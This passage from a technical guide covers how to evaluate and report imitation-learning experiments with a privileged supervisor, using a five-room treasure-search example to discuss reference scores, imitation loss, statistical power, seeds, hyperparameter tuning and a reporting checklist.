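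*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) scales each task's scores between a random and an optimal reference. With a privileged supervisor, the write-up must also state what information the optimal policy has. Averaging over tasks requires choosing how to weight them, and *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) points out that a benchmark with many slight variants of one task gives that task extra weight.

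It is therefore best to report the raw scores alongside four reference points: the supervisor (1), the best uninformed policy (3), the clone (5) and a random policy (5). *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the score of an agent with extra information an "unobtainable but interesting" bar and also recommends a random baseline. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* marks the best possible result for each learner's field of view in the two-dimensional lighthouse experiment, so readers can see how much of a clone's poor score is avoidable.

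In larger tasks, the best score possible without the hidden information is often unknown. The experimenter can instead use the best score any learner has reached without that information, but a method that beats this score may be a better method and not have a leak.

The limit on episode length also belongs in the report. If episodes stop after five visits, the clone without memory appears to average 3.4 visits instead of 5, and it fails to find the treasure in a third of episodes. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* shows the same distortion in the MountainCar task, where a short limit improves the average score and hides the worst runs.

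### Imitation loss beside the score

On the supervisor's recordings, the lowest possible loss without the hidden information is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. The clone without memory, the clone that returns to the same room forever and the perfect searcher all reach it, although their average scores are 5, 16.2 and 3 respectively. The loss on each learner's own histories is more informative: it is 1.61 per visit for the clone without memory and 1.22 for the perfect searcher, which has fewer rooms left to choose from after each visit.

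The loss on held-out recordings can reveal the 50 per cent leak that the average score did not show. If the location also appears in half of those recordings, the clone's loss on them falls to about 0.80, lower than any uninformed policy could achieve on average. The loss will not reveal the leak if the location appears only during the final test.

Ranking policies by their fit to demonstrations can be very misleading on real robots. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared four kinds of policy in 930 attempts to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. The policy whose actions were closest to the held-out demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. Its arm usually never moved. The human demonstrator always moved, so the demonstrations contain no example of this failure, just as the treasure recordings contain no empty rooms.

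Cowling measured the errors over different numbers of steps for different policies, which explains only part of the result. Two policies measured over the same 50 steps had nearly equal errors, 4.98 and 5.11, but succeeded 38 and 73 per cent of the time. When the arm did move, the error predicted the first policy's success well.

Using the validation loss to choose when to stop training can also go wrong. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained a simulated arm to move a chess king and tested each model 1,000 times. With 100 demonstrations, the validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates, when the arm never succeeded. Success later rose to 10 per cent while the loss more than doubled. In an earlier experiment by Mandlekar and colleagues, the best policy on one task succeeded 80.7 per cent of the time, while the policy with the lowest validation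 loss succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time.

### How many episodes and training runs

The standard error of an average over $n$ episodes is $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of single scores. For the perfect searcher, the average squared score is (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25)/5 = 11, so the variance is 11 − 3² = 2 and $\sigma$ is 1.41. For the clone without memory, the variance is $(1-0.2)/0.2^2=20$ and $\sigma$ is 4.47.

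| Test episodes per learner | Standard error, perfect searcher | Standard error, clone | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The true difference between these learners is 2 visits. With 20 episodes each, that is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. With 100 episodes each, it is 4.3 standard errors.

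A hundred episodes are also enough to detect the 30 per cent leak, since 2.4 is more than four standard errors below 3. A 5 per cent leak lowers the perfect searcher's average only to 2.9. The experimenter would need about 1,600 episodes for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, or about half as many episodes if they instead checked the share of treasures found on the first visit.

When trials are scored only as success or failure and the success rate is near one half, *RoboLab* (2026) puts the uncertainty at about ±30 percentage points for ten trials and ±10 for a hundred. Testing two policies on the same starting situations can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that 57 matched pairs can distinguish policies whose success rates differ by 20 points. Matching helps when some situations are harder than others for every policy, which isn't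 the case with five identical rooms.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that scores for partial progress distinguish policies faster than success or failure alone. It also provides a test that lets the experimenter stop early once the evidence is strong enough. Doing this with an ordinary significance test, by checking it after every episode and stopping at the first positive result, would produce too many false positives.

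More test episodes only give a more precise score for one trained learner. A claim about a training method needs several separately trained learners. Suppose the experimenter trains ten and tests each for 1,000 episodes, their true averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, and single scores vary as much as the clone's. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{10}+\frac{20}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.16.$$

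The multiplier for ten runs is 2.26, so the 95 per cent interval is ±0.37. Treating all 10,000 episodes as independent would give ±0.09, which is four times too narrow.

Ten runs may still be too few. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm that fails badly in about 5 per cent of runs, so ten runs have a 60 per cent chance of including no failure. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes an experiment that split ten runs of one algorithm into two groups of five. The groups' learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms.

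The scores of the clone with memory could vary even more. If half of its training runs produce perfect searchers and half produce learners that return to the same room, the average is 9.6, a score typical of neither kind. The report should therefore show the score of every run.

### Equal tuning and separate seeds

Suppose a method averages 3 visits with a fifth of its possible settings and 5 with the rest. An experimenter who tries one random setting can expect a score of 4.6, and one who tries ten and keeps the best can expect 3.2. If one method in a comparison gets ten tries and the other gets one, the first can appear 1.4 visits better even if the two are identical.

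The appendix to *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* describes two ways to avoid this. For Poisoned Doors and the grid tasks with walls and lava, the researchers trained each of 15 methods with 50 random settings, or 750 models per task. They drew learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.5. They also drew the switching point for methods with two training stages and the value of $\alpha$ for versions of ADVISOR. Each draw used a new random seed, so the variation among a method's 50 results reflects both the seed and the settings.

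They then estimated the best score to expect from $K$ settings by averaging the best result over every choice of $K$ from the 50. For example, if three settings scored 3, 4 and 5 visits, the best results of the three pairs would be 3, 3 and 4, so the expected best of two settings is 3.33. Plotting this estimate for every $K$ matters because the winner can change with the amount of tuning. In an example from *Show Your Work* (2019), which introduced this kind of curve, a neural network overtook a simple text classifier only after more than ten settings.

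The second procedure chose the learning rate to favor imitation, because the two-dimensional lighthouse experiment was meant to show imitation failing. For each pairing of supervisor and learner, the researchers trained clones at 100 learning rates, ran each clone for 200 episodes, and picked the rate whose clone agreed most with the supervisor. They then averaged the chosen rates and used that average for every method. This procedure would suit a treasure experiment meant to show that cloning fails, while the first procedure is better for ranking several methods.

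Neither procedure makes the comparison fully equal. GAIL needed a long warm-up in the grid tasks, so it received more supervision and more training updates than the other methods. The *Appendix* acknowledges that this put ADVISOR at a disadvantage.

The final score should come from new training runs with the chosen settings. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends tuning on several seeds and testing on others. It warns that it is unfair to report results on the tuning seeds for one's own method but on test seeds for the methods it is compared with.

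The test episodes also need their own seeds, even though the learner will have seen all five possible treasure positions in training. Separate seeds prevent the test from repeating the training sequence of positions. The environment and the learner need different seeds as well. If both use the same seed and each first draws a random room, the learner may pick the treasure's room every time and score 1 without reading any hidden variable.

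### A reporting checklist

A complete report says what each participant could see at each stage. These entries are for the learner that remembers visited rooms and trains on labels for its own histories:

| Who | Training | Choosing settings | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The treasure's room and the learner's history | The same, for training the candidate learners | Not present |
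| Learner | The rooms it has visited, what it found there, and the supervisor's labels | The same in training; no labels when scored | The rooms it has visited and what it found there |
| Evaluator | Not present | The treasure's room and the number of visits | The treasure's room and the number of visits |
| Experimenter | Training loss | Scores on tuning episodes, for every setting tried | Test scores, only after fixing all settings |

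The rest of the page covers how the experimenter ran the comparison:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | Always names the treasure's room; no errors |
| Teaching budget | 5,000 labels per learner, with queries and environment steps listed separately |
| Tuning | 50 random settings per method, chosen by average visits on tuning episodes |
| Seeds | Separate sets for tuning, final training and testing; different seeds for environment and learner |
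| Sample size | Ten new training runs per method, 1,000 test episodes each, each room used equally often |
| Episode limit | 20 visits, with the share of episodes that reach it |
| Reference points | Supervisor 1, best uninformed policy 3, clone without memory 5, random policy 5 (the last two are 4.9 with the limit) |
| Scores | Average visits with a 95% interval, every run's average, and the success rate on each visit |
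| Imitation loss | On held-out recordings and on the learner's own histories |
| Leak checks | Each check, its result, and any runs excluded because of it |
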